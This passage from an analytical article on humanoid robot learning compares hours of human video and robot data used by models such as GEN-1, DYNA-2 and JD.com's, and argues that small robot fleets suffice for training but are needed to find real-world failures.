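| JoyAI-RA 0.5 (JD.com) | over 53,000 | over 8,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | over 7,200 on Xiaomi's robots, plus public data |
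| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | about 1 per task |
| DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | a few per task |
| JD.com's plan | over 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Robot data is still needed because a policy trained only on video of human hands hasn't learned how far the robot's arm reaches, how its motors lag or how the scene looks from its camera's height. Xiang and colleagues write that training on the target robot remains necessary for their method. For the same reason, *EgoScale* (2026) adds a short training stage on matched human and robot recordings between training on human video and training on the task.

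The amount of robot data needed is small, though, and human data reduces it further. In Ma and colleagues' simulator, training on 5,000 hours of human video and then five robot demonstrations per task gave better results with new backgrounds than 50 demonstrations without the video. At 2,000 hours per robot per year, four robots could collect Xiaomi's 7,200 hours in a year, and 250 could collect JD's million hours in two. The industry shipped about 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. A company can afford to own 250 good robots, so if robots are needed only for the last step, the shortage of data is no reason to sell them cheaply.

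Robot models don't yet work reliably on tasks they haven't practiced. Ma and colleagues tested one on 20 such tasks in the real world. It succeeded 20 percent of the time after training on 14,600 hours of robot data, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised that to 30.5 percent.

Forces are harder to capture because video doesn't record them and simulators handle contact worst. Gloves with touch sensors could measure some of them, but they would slow the work and require more expensive equipment. The camera position is easier to fix. Most human video is filmed from the head, and when Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras at the robot stage of one model's training, its success with new backgrounds fell from 46 percent to about 34. A better design lost only a few percentage points, and adding 1,000 hours of video from people wearing wrist cameras recovered most of those.

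People also rarely make the mistakes that robots make, so kitchen video can't supply the human corrections that worked so well in AgiBot's *SOP* study. Some recoveries do seem to carry over. When somebody bumped a washer out of GEN-1's grip, the robot put it down and gripped it again, or used its other hand, and Generalist says such behaviour lies well outside its training data. But GEN-1 also learns from its own attempts, so Generalist still uses robot experience.

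The best case for a deployed fleet is still very high reliability. Proving a success rate of 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure on the actual robot. At GEN-1's 12 seconds per box, one robot could finish those in ten hours, so testing alone doesn't require a fleet. A fleet is needed to find the torn cartons, because they turn up at customers' sites and not in the laboratory. DYNA-2 fell short of its customer's standard 13 percent of the time at the new site, which only a robot working there could have revealed.

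Rivals also can't buy the recordings of those failures from JD, though they can buy the rest of the data. The recordings are useful only to a company whose robot is already good enough for a customer to keep using it, and by then most of the robot's training data has come from people.
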